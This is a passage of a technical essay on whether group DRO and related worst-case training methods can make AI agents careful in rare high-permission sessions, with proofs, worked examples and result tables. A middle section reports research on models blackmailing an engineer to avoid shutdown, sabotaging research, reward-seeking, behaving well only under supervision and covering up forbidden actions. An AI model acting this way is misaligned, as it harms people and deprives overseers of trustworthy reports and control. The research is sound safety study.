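The proof uses the set of all weighted averages of the group gradients at θ*. This set is convex, meaning it contains the line segment between any two of its points. If the set contains zero, the shares exist. If it does not, let u be its closest point to zero. Every g in the set satisfies g·u ≥ |u|², because otherwise moving from u toward g would lead closer to zero. A small step from θ* to θ* − tu therefore lowers every group's loss by roughly t|u|² or more. This also lowers the highest loss, which is impossible if θ* is a local minimum.

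To illustrate the theorem, suppose a variant of the agent has only routine and high-permission sessions, and that caution raises its routine loss more than it did for Model Y. The routine loss is 0.01 + 0.04θ², and the high-permission loss is 0.01 + 0.49(1 − θ)². The worst-group loss is lowest at θ = 7/9, where both losses are about 0.034. The gradients there are 0.062 and −0.218, which cancel if 7/9 of the data are routine and 2/9 are high-permission. A developer who collected data with 22% high-permission sessions and minimized the ordinary average would get the same agent. With the natural share of 0.01%, the average would be lowest at θ ≈ 0.001, which is close to Model X.

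Słowik and Bottou extend the theorem to infinite families of distributions under some technical conditions, which makes it relevant to adversarial training. For images, the extension implies that the adversarially robust solution is a stationary point of the average loss on some distribution of training images. But that distribution depends on which changes to an image the developer allows the adversary to make, so nobody could have collected it without first deciding which changes to allow.

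### Choosing a mixture means choosing acceptable losses

The converse holds for a version of DRO that subtracts a calibration constant r_g from each group's loss before taking the maximum. Konti and colleagues' excess-loss objective is the case where r_g is the lowest loss achievable in group g. Słowik and Bottou prove that any local minimum θ* of the average loss on any mixture is also a local solution to this problem, with r_g = L_g(θ*). With those constants, every difference L_g(θ*) − r_g is zero, so lowering the maximum would require lowering every group's loss at once. That would also lower the average, which no point near θ* can do because θ* is a local minimum of the average.

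The constants show what a developer implicitly accepts by choosing a mixture. For the two-group agent, they are as follows.

| High-permission share of training data | θ | Constant for routine sessions | Constant for high-permission sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.001 | 0.010 | 0.499 |
| 22% | 0.778 | 0.034 | 0.034 |
| 50% | 0.925 | 0.044 | 0.013 |

Average-case training on natural traffic therefore also solves a worst-case problem, but one in which the developer tolerates failure in half of all high-permission sessions, a target few developers would explicitly choose.

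Słowik and Bottou conclude that DRO shifts the difficulty to formulating the problem, since someone still has to set the constants or decide which distributions to include. They add that people may disagree sharply about which losses are acceptable. Their result also suggests that even a sufficiently unbiased dataset would not resolve this, because the right data mixture depends on the same judgments. A developer who works on the data instead still makes those judgments, perhaps without noticing.

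### Where the equivalence fails

A stationary point need not be a minimum. For convex losses it always is, so the equivalence is exact. For other losses, Słowik and Bottou give a counterexample with a single parameter w and two groups:

L₁(w) = tanh(1 + w) + εw²

L₂(w) = tanh(1 − w) + εw²

The function tanh rises from −1 to 1 in an S-shape, and ε is a tiny positive number that only ensures that each loss has a minimum. Leaving out the ε terms gives these values:

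| w | L₁ | L₂ | Higher of the two | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.762 | 0.762 | 0.762 | 0.762 |
| 1 | 0.964 | 0.000 | 0.964 | 0.482 |
| 2 | 0.995 | −0.762 | 0.995 | 0.117 |

Negative values of w give the same figures with the groups swapped. The DRO solution is w = 0, which minimizes the higher of the two losses. The average loss has zero gradient there, as the theorem requires, but it is at a local maximum, so any small perturbation would move average-case training toward a solution where one group does much better and the other does worse. No other mixture of the groups helps, because both loss curves bend downward at w = 0 and so does every weighted average of them. Sagawa and colleagues had already shown the same gap with a two-point example in which no fixed weighting could match the DRO solution.

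Słowik and Bottou doubt that the counterexample matters much for large networks. If every group's loss curves upward at the DRO solution, then so does the loss on every mixture, and the stationary point is a true minimum. They cite evidence that large networks mostly train through regions that are flat or curve upward, though they say a definitive claim would need more evidence and a formal theory. They add that a common kind of DRO algorithm, which repeatedly trains on a mixture and then adjusts it, would not find w = 0 either. As the weight of the neglected group grew, the model would eventually jump from one side of zero to the other. So the counterexample disproves an exact equivalence, but it gives a developer little reason to expect better results from that kind of algorithm than from a well-chosen fixed mixture.

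### Classification errors

For some uncertainty sets, the worst-case objective does not usefully change the mixture. Hu, Niu and colleagues (2018) proved in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* that DRO applied to classification can return a classifier that is optimal for the training distribution, which average-case training already aims for. They found this surprising because DRO is meant to prepare a classifier for a different distribution.

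The reason is easiest to see when each error scores 1 and each correct answer scores 0. An adversary who can reweight individual examples will always move weight from correct answers to errors. How much damage this does depends only on the overall error rate p. For a chi-squared set of radius r, the worst-case error rate is

p + √( r × p × (1 − p) )

up to a maximum of 1. This rises with p until it reaches the maximum, so the model with the lowest ordinary error rate also has the lowest worst-case rate. With r = 9, the original Model X scores about 0.31 and Model Y about 0.34. The chi-squared objective prefers X, just as the average does, even though X fails in half of its high-permission sessions. The all-or-nothing catastrophe loss discussed earlier made CVaR redundant for the same reason.

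This is a strong argument against relying on such sets when all errors count equally, but it does not apply to group DRO. The adversary in group DRO has to reweight a whole group, successes included, so the result depends on which groups contain the failures. Grading failures by severity also avoids the problem, as it did for CVaR. Both remedies require information from the developer that the error counts do not contain.

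### Models that fit every example

Even when the groups are named, reweighting them can have no effect, because large networks can often fit every example in their training data. A loss that is never negative is at its minimum when it reaches zero, so if it is zero on every example, all the gradients are zero. The group DRO update multiplies the gradient by the group's weight, so raising that weight from one ten-thousandth to one-third would then leave the update at zero.

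Many parameter settings may fit the training data perfectly and still behave differently on new inputs. The setting that training reaches then depends on regularization, which means measures that discourage a model from memorizing, such as a penalty on large parameters. Słowik and Bottou use this to explain why reweighting has had mixed results in large networks, including Byrd and Lipton's 2019 finding that it did not improve average test error.

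They suggest thinking of regularization as replacing each example with many slightly altered copies. A model that cannot fit every copy still has some loss in each group, so the group weights matter again. But DRO then has practically the same effect as rebalancing the dataset, so the developer still gains little from the worst-case objective itself.

The argument is strongest for small datasets that a model sees many times. An agent that trains repeatedly on the same 100 high-permission sessions may handle all of them correctly and still delete the wrong archive in a new one. The argument is weaker in reinforcement learning, where the model keeps generating new attempts. As long as some of them fail, there is still a loss to reweight.

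### Teaching the reasons for good behavior

If weighting training examples has so little influence on what a model does with new inputs, their content may matter more. The best evidence for this in alignment comes from Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), which investigated misbehavior in Claude 4 models. In fictional test scenarios, these models sometimes took drastic actions such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down.

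Kutasov and colleagues mainly blame a gap in the training data. Nearly all safety training at the time consisted of ordinary chats without tools. They think that when a model trained this way acted as an agent in a dramatic situation, it fell back on what it had learned from general text, including science fiction about badly behaved AI. Consistent with this, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

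The researchers first generated thousands of scenarios similar to the tests, in which the model could reach its goal by acting unethically, and trained Sonnet 4 on responses that refused to do so. In a second version, the responses also discussed the ethics of the choice. In a third dataset, a user rather than the model faces the dilemma and asks for advice, and the model gives a thoughtful answer in line with Anthropic's constitution, the document that describes how Claude should behave and why. The table shows how often the resulting models misbehaved, averaged over tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime. Tokens are the words and word fragments that a model processes.

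| Training data | Tokens | Misbehavior in tests |
|---|---|---|
| No additional data | 0 | 22% |
| Test-like scenarios, good actions | 30 million | 15% |
| Test-like scenarios, good actions with ethical reasoning | about 30 million | 3% |
| The same, with more scenarios | about 85 million | 1% |
| Ethical advice to users | 3 million | 1% |

Every response in the first set of scenarios showed the right action, yet the misbehavior rate fell by only about a third. Adding the reasoning lowered it far more with a similar amount of data. The quality of the advice was just as important. As a last step, an AI model had revised each answer to match the constitution more closely, and without that revision the rate was 19%.

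The wider audits are more relevant to this dispute. Training on test-like scenarios reduced misbehavior on the tests but not in a separate automated audit that covered many other situations. The model trained on the advice dataset had the best audit result of those compared, although that dataset looked much less like the tests. Similarly, the released model Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on test-like scenarios and almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests, but it misbehaved far more often than later models in situations unlike its training data. Kutasov and colleagues warn that training on the test can be worse than useless as a safety measure, because it makes misalignment harder to detect without removing much of it.

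A developer who treated the test scenarios as the worst group would risk the same outcome. Group DRO would raise the scenarios' weight until the measured loss fell, but the audits might not improve. The experiments did not include a DRO method, so they show that some data generalize better than others, but not that a worst-case objective would have failed on the better data.

Other experiments support the emphasis on content. Training on documents about the constitution, together with stories about AIs that behave well, reduced blackmail from 65% to 19% in one test, though the stories were not about blackmail. Kutasov and colleagues found that the improvement from such documents persisted through further reinforcement learning. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) gave two models identical alignment training but first trained them on documents describing different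 sets of intended values, and the models generalized differently. Since the later examples and their weights were the same, neither can explain the difference.

### Doubts about generalization

Seven months after *Teaching Claude Why*, another Anthropic team was less hopeful. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. Lindsey's reasons for the team's new priorities include AI systems attacking real people's computers and trying to cover up forbidden actions.

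The two accounts are compatible. Most of the datasets that Kutasov and colleagues compared were variants of the test-like scenarios, and they found the advice dataset only after trying many others. They say they do not fully understand why their methods work, and they tested them mainly on small and medium-sized models. Developers therefore do not yet have a set procedure for improving the data. They have to try different datasets and check each against situations that were not used to design it, and those checks may miss the rare situation that matters.

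Varied data may also have a drawback. Kutasov and colleagues found that misbehavior fell faster during reinforcement learning when they made the safety training more varied by adding more complex instructions and tools that the model did not need. But Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, predicts that for a fixed amount of computation, more varied reinforcement learning favors strategies that work in many environments. One such strategy is reward-seeking, in which the model works out what will score well and does that.

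The underlying idea resembles natural selection. In *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026), the Price equation from evolutionary biology describes how reinforcement learning can spread a trait that the reward does not target. In its simplest form, the equation is

change in a trait's share = covariance(reward, trait) / mean reward

Suppose 20% of a model's responses involve reasoning about the grader, and 60% of these succeed, compared with 50% of the others. The mean reward is 0.52, and the covariance between reasoning about the grader and reward is 0.016. If training reinforces responses in proportion to their success, the share that reason about the grader rises from 20% to about 23% in one round, even though nobody rewarded that reasoning directly. Such reasoning may help in all of 100 training environments, so it can spread in all of them, while a trick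 that works in only one environment spreads only there.

In *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (2026), Alexander Meinke, one of the Apollo researchers, illustrates why this matters for safety with a model that could cheat on a programming task but does the work properly because it expects a grader to notice. Such a model behaves well under supervision but may misbehave once it concludes that the grader is absent or easy to fool. It could also do well on Kutasov and colleagues' tests if it suspected it was being tested.

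It is still uncertain how strongly training produces reward-seeking. Apollo Research and OpenAI reported earlier in 2026 that versions of OpenAI's o3 model sided more with their grader, against users or developers, as reinforcement learning went on. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, a blog post by vigji (2026), describes an attempt to replicate the effect on the open model Olmo 3, where it did not appear. Because this was a training-course project that used a different model, it suggests that the effect isn't universal but is only weak evidence that o3 was an exception.

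The prediction is also about reinforcement learning, so it may not apply to training on documents and written advice, which doesn't use a reward to select among the model's own attempts. It doesn't support worst-group training either. A reward-seeking model would have a low loss in every group that a grader checks, so group DRO would not raise any group's weight.

### DRO as a way to find the mixture

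Advocates of worst-group training can accept the equivalence and still defend their method. The theorem establishes that a suitable mixture exists, but a developer generally does not know that mixture before solving the DRO problem. The right share for the two-group agent is 22%, which a developer could not infer from the figure of 0.01% for natural traffic.

Słowik and Bottou describe an algorithm that finds it. In the simplest version, the developer starts with equal amounts of data from each group, trains the model, measures each group's loss, adds another copy of the worst group's data, and trains again. For the two-group agent, the algorithm proceeds as follows.

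| Copies of routine data | Copies of high-permission data | θ | Routine loss | High-permission loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.925 | 0.044 | 0.013 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.860 | 0.040 | 0.020 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.803 | 0.036 | 0.029 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.754 | 0.033 | 0.040 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.860 | 0.040 | 0.020 |
| 5 | 2 | 0.831 | 0.038 | 0.024 |
| 6 | 2 | 0.803 | 0.036 | 0.029 |
| 7 | 2 | 0.778 | 0.034 | 0.034 |

After seven additions the losses are equal, and high-permission sessions make up 2/9 of the data. With two groups, a developer could do as well by trying a few mixtures and comparing the results. With twenty groups there are far too many mixtures to try, so an automatic procedure is much more useful. The worst source also changed often in the experiments by Zang and colleagues, which suggests that the best weights may shift during training.

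This reply rebuts the claim that DRO is redundant, but DRO can only mix the data it has. Reweighting the test-like scenarios would not have produced the advice dataset, which came from people asking what those scenarios had failed to teach. Słowik and Bottou recommend that, before using DRO, developers find the best performance the model can reach on each group in isolation. If a model that concentrates on high-permission sessions still fails in 20% of them, no mixture will bring the rate down to 1%, and the developer should find out whether the data, the labels or the model is at fault. If it fails in only 1%, the remaining difficulty is combining that skill with the agent's other tasks, and DRO can help with that.

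## Whether worst-group training improves behavior on unseen inputs

Group DRO reduces the loss on training examples, but an agent must also handle sessions that were not in the training data. Many of these will resemble sessions it was trained on. Some will belong to a known group but be unlike any training example in it, and a few may belong to no group the developer listed. Most of the evidence for worst-group training concerns new examples that resemble the training data.

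### Birds, faces and sentence pairs

Sagawa and colleagues tested group DRO on three datasets in which a misleading cue usually points to the right answer:

- Waterbirds has 4,795 training photographs of birds on artificial backgrounds. Waterbirds usually appear on water and landbirds on land, and only 56 images show a waterbird on land.
- CelebA has 162,770 celebrity faces, which the model classifies by hair color. Only 1,387 of them show blond men.
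- MultiNLI has 206,175 pairs of sentences. The model decides whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Words such as "never" usually signal a contradiction, but in 1,521 pairs the second sentence follows from the first despite such a word.

The smallest group therefore makes up roughly 1% of each dataset. The table gives accuracy, in percent, on new examples from whichever group did worst.

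| Training | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average-case, to convergence | 60.0 | 41.1 | 65.7 |
| Average-case, strong penalty on large parameters | 21.3 | 37.8 | no gain |
| Group DRO, strong penalty on large parameters | 84.6 | 86.7 | no gain |
| Average-case, stopped early | 6.7 | 25.0 | 66.0 |
| Group DRO, stopped early | 86.0 | 88.3 | 77.7 |

Group DRO did about as badly as average-case training on the worst groups of new examples when models were trained to convergence, meaning until they fit the training data almost perfectly. Overall accuracy on new examples did not show this problem, since the average-trained models scored 97.3%, 94.8% and 82.5%.

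Group DRO helped only when combined with regularization. On Waterbirds with the strong penalty, its worst-group accuracy was 84.6%, compared with 21.3% for average-case training. This gap exaggerates the benefit of group DRO because the penalty had made the average-trained model much worse. Compared with the best average-trained model in the table, group DRO raised worst-group accuracy by 26 points on Waterbirds, 47 on CelebA and 12 on MultiNLI. With early stopping, it lowered average accuracy by 1 to 3 points.

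### Why regularization mattered

The converged models classified at least 99.9% of training examples correctly even in the worst group, which left almost no loss to reweight. Their failures came from the generalization gap (the difference between performance on training and new examples), which was small on average but large for the rare groups.

A network can fit the Waterbirds training set by using the background for most images and memorizing the 56 waterbirds on land. It would then make no training errors but misclassify the next waterbird on land. Strong regularization makes memorization harder, so the network has to give up some training accuracy. Average-case training gives it up on these 56 images, because getting them all wrong lowers overall training accuracy by only 1.2 points. With strong regularization, average-case training's accuracy on the worst group fell to 35.7%, even on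 the training images. Group DRO minimizes the worst group's loss, so it can't neglect these images. It reached 97.5% training accuracy on its worst group, and most of this carried over to new images.

Sagawa and colleagues raised the usual regularization penalty 10,000-fold on Waterbirds and 1,000-fold on CelebA. On MultiNLI, a stronger penalty did not help, but early stopping did. A developer would have to find the right setting by testing on held-out examples from the rare group, which are scarce by definition.

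Even with regularization, the model on Waterbirds was 15.4 points less accurate on new images than on training images for the smallest group, compared with 1.0 point for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore tried a version of group DRO that pushes training loss lower in groups where they expected a larger gap.

### Balancing the data instead

A developer who knows the groups could simply balance the data and minimize the ordinary average loss. Polina Kirichenko and colleagues do this with little compute by training a network normally and then retraining only its last layer on balanced data. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (Jo, Kim and Chae, 2025) compares a version of this method with group DRO, which also needs group labels.

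On Waterbirds, retraining the last layer gave nearly the same worst-group accuracy as group DRO (90.2% against 90.6%) and a higher average accuracy (97.0% against 92.7%). This suggests that the ordinary network had already learned to recognize the birds and that only its last layer relied too heavily on the background. On CelebA, however, the retrained network reached only 80.7% in the worst group, against 89.3% for group DRO.

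Another balancing method did better there. It starts with a small balanced set, adds the remaining data in stages, and reached 91.0% on CelebA and 90.3% on Waterbirds. So good worst-group accuracy on these datasets does not require a worst-case objective, as one would expect from Słowik and Bottou's theorem. But both alternatives depend on the same knowledge of which group the model does poorly on.

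### When the group itself changes

All these tests draw new examples from the same groups as the training data. Jo and colleagues also tested what happens when the contents of the rare group change. In CelebA, the rare group consisted of blond men without glasses during training and blond men with glasses during testing. In images of handwritten digits where color is a misleading cue, they rotated the rare group's test images by 90 degrees. The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent, averaged over three runs.

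| Method | CelebA | CelebA, changed group | Digits | Digits, changed group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average-case training | 47.7 | not tested | 3.4 | not tested |
| Group DRO | 89.3 | 59.8 | 73.1 | 65.9 |
| Last-layer retraining | 80.7 | 50.3 | 59.8 | 28.0 |
| Balanced set, expanded in stages | 91.0 | 56.3 | 72.6 | 65.3 |
| Jo and colleagues' method | 90.4 | 72.1 | 73.6 | 71.8 |

Group DRO's performance fell by about 30 points when the people in the test images wore glasses. The group label still applied to these images, but the group's training examples no longer represented them. The balancing methods' performance fell at least as much on CelebA, so the weakness is not specific to worst-case objectives. Jo and colleagues did not include average-case training in the changed tests, so we can't tell from their results how much of group DRO's original advantage remained.

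A milder change reduced accuracy less. When the researchers trained on waterfowl and tested on seabirds in the Waterbirds dataset, Group DRO's accuracy fell from 94.1% to 91.7% with corrected labels. With the original labels, it appeared to rise from 90.6% to 91.7%, but only because they misclassify three species of landbird as waterbirds.

Jo and colleagues' own method adds latent adversarial training to group DRO. The adversary may move the internal representation of an example from group g by at most

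ε_g = ε / √n_g

where n_g is the number of training examples in the group and ε is a constant that the developer chooses. A group with 100 examples therefore gets ten times the distance of a group with 10,000, because a small sample is a less reliable guide to what the group contains. This recovered about 12 of the 30 points lost on CelebA.

For an agent, a new tool could be the equivalent of the glasses. Suppose every high-permission session in training involved deleting files, and the agent later gets a tool for closing customer accounts. Sessions that use the new tool still belong to the high-permission group, but they may differ from the training examples much more than a face with glasses differs from one without.

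### Moving a model from one state to another

When developers guard against every distribution within some distance of the training data instead of naming the groups, the results are less encouraging. Namkoong's *Toward a inductive modeling language for distribution shifts* analyzes 10,000 DRO models that predict income or health insurance coverage from US census data and have to work in states other than the one they were trained on. The choice between decision trees, linear models and neural networks mattered much more than the choice of uncertainty set. DRO did not reliably help even in the state where a model performed worst.

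Namkoong helped develop several of these methods, so this is an unusually frank assessment. One proposed reason is that the worst-case distribution DRO constructed from Californian data did not match the distributions in the states where the model had to work.

Many of the real shifts also changed the relationship between inputs and correct answers. Such a change was the main cause in 80% of 169 cases in which a model did markedly worse in a new population. A model trained in California without information about language did poorly in Puerto Rico, where language affects the outcome, and adding that information to the training data improved its performance. Reweighting can't supply information that the model never receives. Similarly, an agent that can't determine from a session whether a file has a backup won't learn when deletion is safe, whatever the group weights.

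These results are stronger evidence against broad uncertainty sets than against group DRO, because few of the tests used group DRO. They also concern ordinary prediction errors on tabular data, so they are only indirect evidence about language models.

### Preference training for groups of people

The earliest uses of group DRO in aligning language models dealt with disagreement between people. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on prompts for which a person preferred one response to another. For each comparison, it calculates a margin:

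M = β × [ log( π(preferred) / π_ref(preferred) ) − log( π(rejected) / π_ref(rejected) ) ]

Here π is the model's probability of giving a response, π_ref is its probability before this training, and β is a positive constant. The loss is log(1 + e^(−M)), which falls as the model shifts probability toward the preferred response. Ordinary DPO averages this loss over all comparisons, so the largest group of people has the most influence.

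*Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (Ramesh, Hu and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method that minimizes the loss of the worst-served group. The method also adds the group's identity to the prompt, so the model can answer differently for different groups. MaxMin-RLHF (Souradip Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024) learns a separate reward function for each subpopulation and trains one policy to be robust across them.

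Ramesh and colleagues tested their method on survey questions from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan, with 309 to 712 questions per country. They trained Gemma-2B, a 2-billion-parameter model, to prefer each country's most popular answer to a randomly chosen alternative. Over five runs, the method raised accuracy for the worst-served country and narrowed the differences between countries.

A separate simulation compared group DRO with a simple form of balancing that weights each group in inverse proportion to its size. Group DRO did better, especially when one group's preferences were harder to learn as well as rarer. This is because group DRO gives more weight to groups with high loss, whatever the cause, while weighting by size corrects only for rarity.

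Ramesh and colleagues acknowledge that improving the worst group often lowers average performance. They also found that worst-group training had little advantage over standard methods when groups were similar in size and difficulty. An agent's high-permission sessions would differ from its routine ones in both number and difficulty, so they are a more favorable case for worst-group training, though they may be much rarer than any group in the survey.

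### The three-level method

In *TPO*, Jian and Yang (2026) tested group weights alone and combined with two other protections. Their main experiment used short texts about emotions. A clustering algorithm divided the training data into six groups with shares of 40%, 25%, 15%, 10%, 7% and 3%, and the test data contained equal amounts of each group.

One of the added protections makes worst-case changes to the numerical representation of each prompt, much as Jo and colleagues do with images. The other assumes that up to a fraction ρ of the preference labels may be wrong. Flipping a label changes the DPO loss by exactly M, so when M is positive the worst-case loss is

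log(1 + e^(−M)) + ρM

The ordinary DPO loss always falls as the margin M grows, but this version's loss is lowest at M = log((1 − ρ)/ρ), or about 2.9 when ρ is 5%. This stops the model from becoming overconfident about labels that might be wrong.

The table shows how often the models ranked the preferred response first in their worst group, in percent, when the mix of groups changed.

| Training | Qwen2.5-0.5B | Llama-3.2-1B |
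|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 76.15 | 83.44 |
| Group weights only | 76.76 | 83.39 |
| All three protections | 81.65 | 83.50 |

Group weights alone made almost no difference, even though they are meant to protect against changes in the mix of groups. On the Qwen model, changing the prompts without group weights gave 80.43%, so most of the improvement there probably came from robustness within groups.

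The experiment was a limited test of group weights, however. Jian and Yang let at most a fifth of the total weight move between groups, so the smallest group's weight could never exceed 23%. They also chose the settings with the best average accuracy on validation data that kept the original, uneven mix of groups, whereas Sagawa and colleagues chose settings by worst-group accuracy. A developer who tunes a worst-group method for average accuracy may end up with a weak version of it.

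The added computation was modest. In a larger training run on two processors, group weights added about 3.5 minutes and all three protections added about 15. Data would be a bigger constraint for rare conditions. For a simplified class of models, Jian and Yang prove a bound on the error in the learned parameters. The bound is roughly inversely proportional to the fourth root of the number of examples in the smallest group, so halving it would take about 16 times as many examples from that group.

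### Difficulty levels in mathematics

*Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (January 2026) defines groups by difficulty. The method tracks how often a model solves each problem and sorts the problems into bins, which change as the model improves. One version gives more weight to bins with a high loss. The other allows more attempts at problems in bins where the outcome is uncertain, while keeping the average at four attempts per problem.

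The researchers trained three Qwen3 models on about 14,000 mathematics problems and compared both versions with GRPO (the reinforcement-learning algorithm described earlier, not group-robust preference optimization). The table gives the percentage of benchmark problems that a model solved at least once in eight attempts, measured at the best point in each training run.

| Model size | GRPO | Reweighted problems | Reallocated attempts |
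|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion parameters | 50.7 | 55.7 | 56.1 |
| 4 billion | 56.3 | 63.7 | 62.3 |
| 8 billion | 62.0 | 67.6 | 67.8 |

These results are averages, so they show that accounting for difficulty during training improved general skill. A smaller study on the MATH benchmark measured the worst group directly. Accuracy on a single attempt rose from 33.9% with GRPO to 37.7% with group DRO on fixed categories, and to 39.6% with the new reweighting method. In the 4-billion-parameter model, reweighting increased the time spent processing rewards in each training step from 0.04 to 0.36 seconds.

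GRPO scores attempts at a problem relative to one another, so if every attempt fails, they all score zero and giving the problem more weight changes nothing. Consistent with this, the method's weights early in training favored problems that the model solved more often than was typical of the training set. An agent that mishandles a dangerous session on every attempt would likewise learn nothing from extra weight on it, so the developer would have to show it a good response or give partial credit for a less harmful one.

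### Difficult passages within a response

*Distributionally Robust Token Optimization in RLHF* (Jin, Hu and Paschalidis, April 2026) applies DRO on a much smaller scale. It divides each response into up to eight passages, cutting at words the model gave low probability, since these often mark a new step in the reasoning. It then gives more weight to the passages with the highest loss, within either a chi-squared set or a set based on Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence.

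The researchers trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters on 10,000 mathematics examples and tested it on questions that differed from the training data in various ways. The figures are accuracy percentages.

| Test | Same method without DRO | Chi-squared set | KL set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grade-school mathematics | 73.2 | 78.7 | 77.3 |
| Same problems, prompt asks for step-by-step reasoning | 74.4 | 79.5 | 77.4 |
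| Same problems in Spanish | 66.0 | 66.8 | 67.6 |
| Competition mathematics | 18.0 | 22.4 | 18.8 |
| Graduate-level science | 26.3 | 27.3 | 26.3 |

The largest gains were on the grade-school problems, which were closest to the training data. When the language or subject changed, the gains were 1.6 points or less. If DRO mainly protected against unfamiliar inputs, the gains should have been larger on the problems least like the training data. In a separate experiment that trained and tested on the same grade-school dataset, DRO brought no gain.

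A second set of tests used a Qwen model on programming problems. On one benchmark, DRO raised accuracy from 60.6% to about 70%, but ordinary training on example solutions had already reached 69.4%. Part of the improvement may therefore have come from undoing damage caused by the underlying reinforcement-learning method.

Jin and colleagues ran each configuration only once, so some of the smaller differences could be due to chance. The method increased training time by 16% to 17%. They note that the method offers no formal guarantee against worst-case safety failures.

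### How far these groups are from rare dangers

In the language-model experiments, the groups are national populations, clusters of similar texts, difficulty levels or passages within an answer. None of these groups is defined by conditions where an error would be catastrophic. A wrong answer to a hard mathematics problem does no more damage than a wrong answer to an easy one. A model that fails the hard problem usually lacks a skill, whereas an agent in a high-permission session may know how to check before deleting something and still not do so.

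The groups are also much more common than the conditions that motivate the worst-group template. The smallest country supplied about 12% of the survey data and the smallest emotion cluster 3%. Even MultiNLI's smallest group had 1,521 examples. A dataset the size of MultiNLI would contain about 21 high-permission sessions if they occurred at their natural rate of one in 10,000.

The image experiments are closer to the alignment problem in one respect, because the model has to ignore a cue that, like a proxy goal, is nearly always right. Group DRO greatly improved results on new examples of the groups it trained on. But the researchers knew the misleading cue in advance and used it to define the groups. Success with 56 photographs is a reason to try the method on rare agent sessions, but it doesn't show that caution learned in one dangerous situation would carry over to another.

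### An experiment that would settle the question

A direct test would need a simulator that can produce many kinds of irreversible action, such as deleting data, sending payments, revoking access and publishing documents. If there were ten kinds, for example, the researchers would train agents on six of them, at a natural rate of one session in 10,000, and exclude the other four from training.

They would compare five methods:

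1. Average-case training on the natural mix of sessions.
2. Group DRO with strong regularization.
3. Average-case training on a fixed mix that matches the average group weights from the group DRO run.
4. Group DRO with worst-case changes within each group.
5. Average-case training on data that also explain why caution matters, as in the experiments by Kutasov and colleagues.

Every method would use the same high-permission examples, apart from the added explanations, with equal computation and tuning effort. The fixed mix separates the benefit of a worst-case objective from the benefit of seeing more high-permission sessions.

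The researchers would test each method on new sessions of the six familiar kinds, versions of those sessions with unfamiliar tools, and the four excluded kinds. Some sessions should require an irreversible action, since otherwise an agent that refused everything would get a perfect score. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between a 1% and a 2% failure rate at the usual 5% significance level, they would need about 2,300 test sessions per method in each category. They would also need to repeat the training several times, because the accuracy of the staged balancing method varied by about 11 points between runs in the CelebA test with glasses.

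If group DRO outperformed the fixed mix on the four excluded kinds, it would be a good template for alignment, because the objective itself would have produced caution that generalizes. If it did better only on the six familiar kinds, it would still be useful against dangers that developers can list. If the two methods tied, group DRO would be useful mainly for finding the right proportions. And if the data with explanations did best on the excluded kinds, developers would gain more from improving the content of the examples than from changing their weights.

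## Who defines the groups when the dangerous one is unknown

Group DRO needs a list of groups, but an agent's developer may not know which sessions are dangerous. Minimizing conditional value at risk (CVaR), the mean loss over the worst fraction α of cases, needs no such list. However, if a dangerous group makes up much less than α of the cases, its failures can barely raise that mean.

### Dilution in the worst 1%

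Suppose the hypothetical agent's developer sets α at 1% and scores each session by the expected loss of its group. Under Model X, the worst 1% of a day's million sessions consists of the 100 high-permission sessions, at 0.50 each, and the 9,900 unusual ones, at 0.02 each:

(100 × 0.50 + 9,900 × 0.02) / 10,000 = 0.0248

Under Model Y, high-permission sessions have the lowest loss of all, so 100 routine sessions take their place in the tail:

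(100 × 0.012 + 9,900 × 0.02) / 10,000 ≈ 0.0199

X fails fifty times as often as Y in high-permission sessions, but its CVaR is only 25% higher. A CVaR of 0.0248 does not limit the failure rate of a group this size, because even if all 100 sessions failed, they would add only 0.01 to the total.

| α | Sessions in the tail | CVaR, X | CVaR, Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50,000 | 0.0130 | 0.0136 |
| 1% | 10,000 | 0.0248 | 0.0199 |
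| 0.1% | 1,000 | 0.068 | 0.020 |
| 0.01% | 100 | 0.50 | 0.02 |

At 5%, CVaR even ranks X higher. The full difference appears only when α is as small as the dangerous group, so the developer has to know roughly how rare the danger is. A smaller α also leaves fewer examples in the tail, so errors in the data matter more. A judge that wrongly records a failure in one session in a thousand produces about 1,000 false failures a day, ten times the size of a 100-session tail.

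The calculation also makes CVaR look better than it would in practice, because it scores each session by its group's expected loss, which requires knowing the groups. *Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo et al., 2021) examined CVaR applied to the losses of individual examples. On the Waterbirds photographs, the best-performing α was 20%, although the worst group made up only 1.2% of the training images. That group's share of the tail varied between 1% and 10% during training. On the CelebA faces, the best α was 0.85%, but the tail contained only 13% of the worst group's examples. CVaR raised worst-group accuracy from 72.6% to 75.9% on Waterbirds and from 47.2% to 64.4% on CelebA, while group DRO, which uses group labels, reached 91.4% and 88.9%.

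### Using the errors of a first model

The method that Liu and colleagues propose replaces CVaR's shifting tail with a fixed list of examples:

1. Train an ordinary model for a limited number of steps.
2. List the training examples that it gets wrong.
3. Copy each listed example λ times into the training set, and include every other example once.
4. Train a second model on the enlarged set in the ordinary way.

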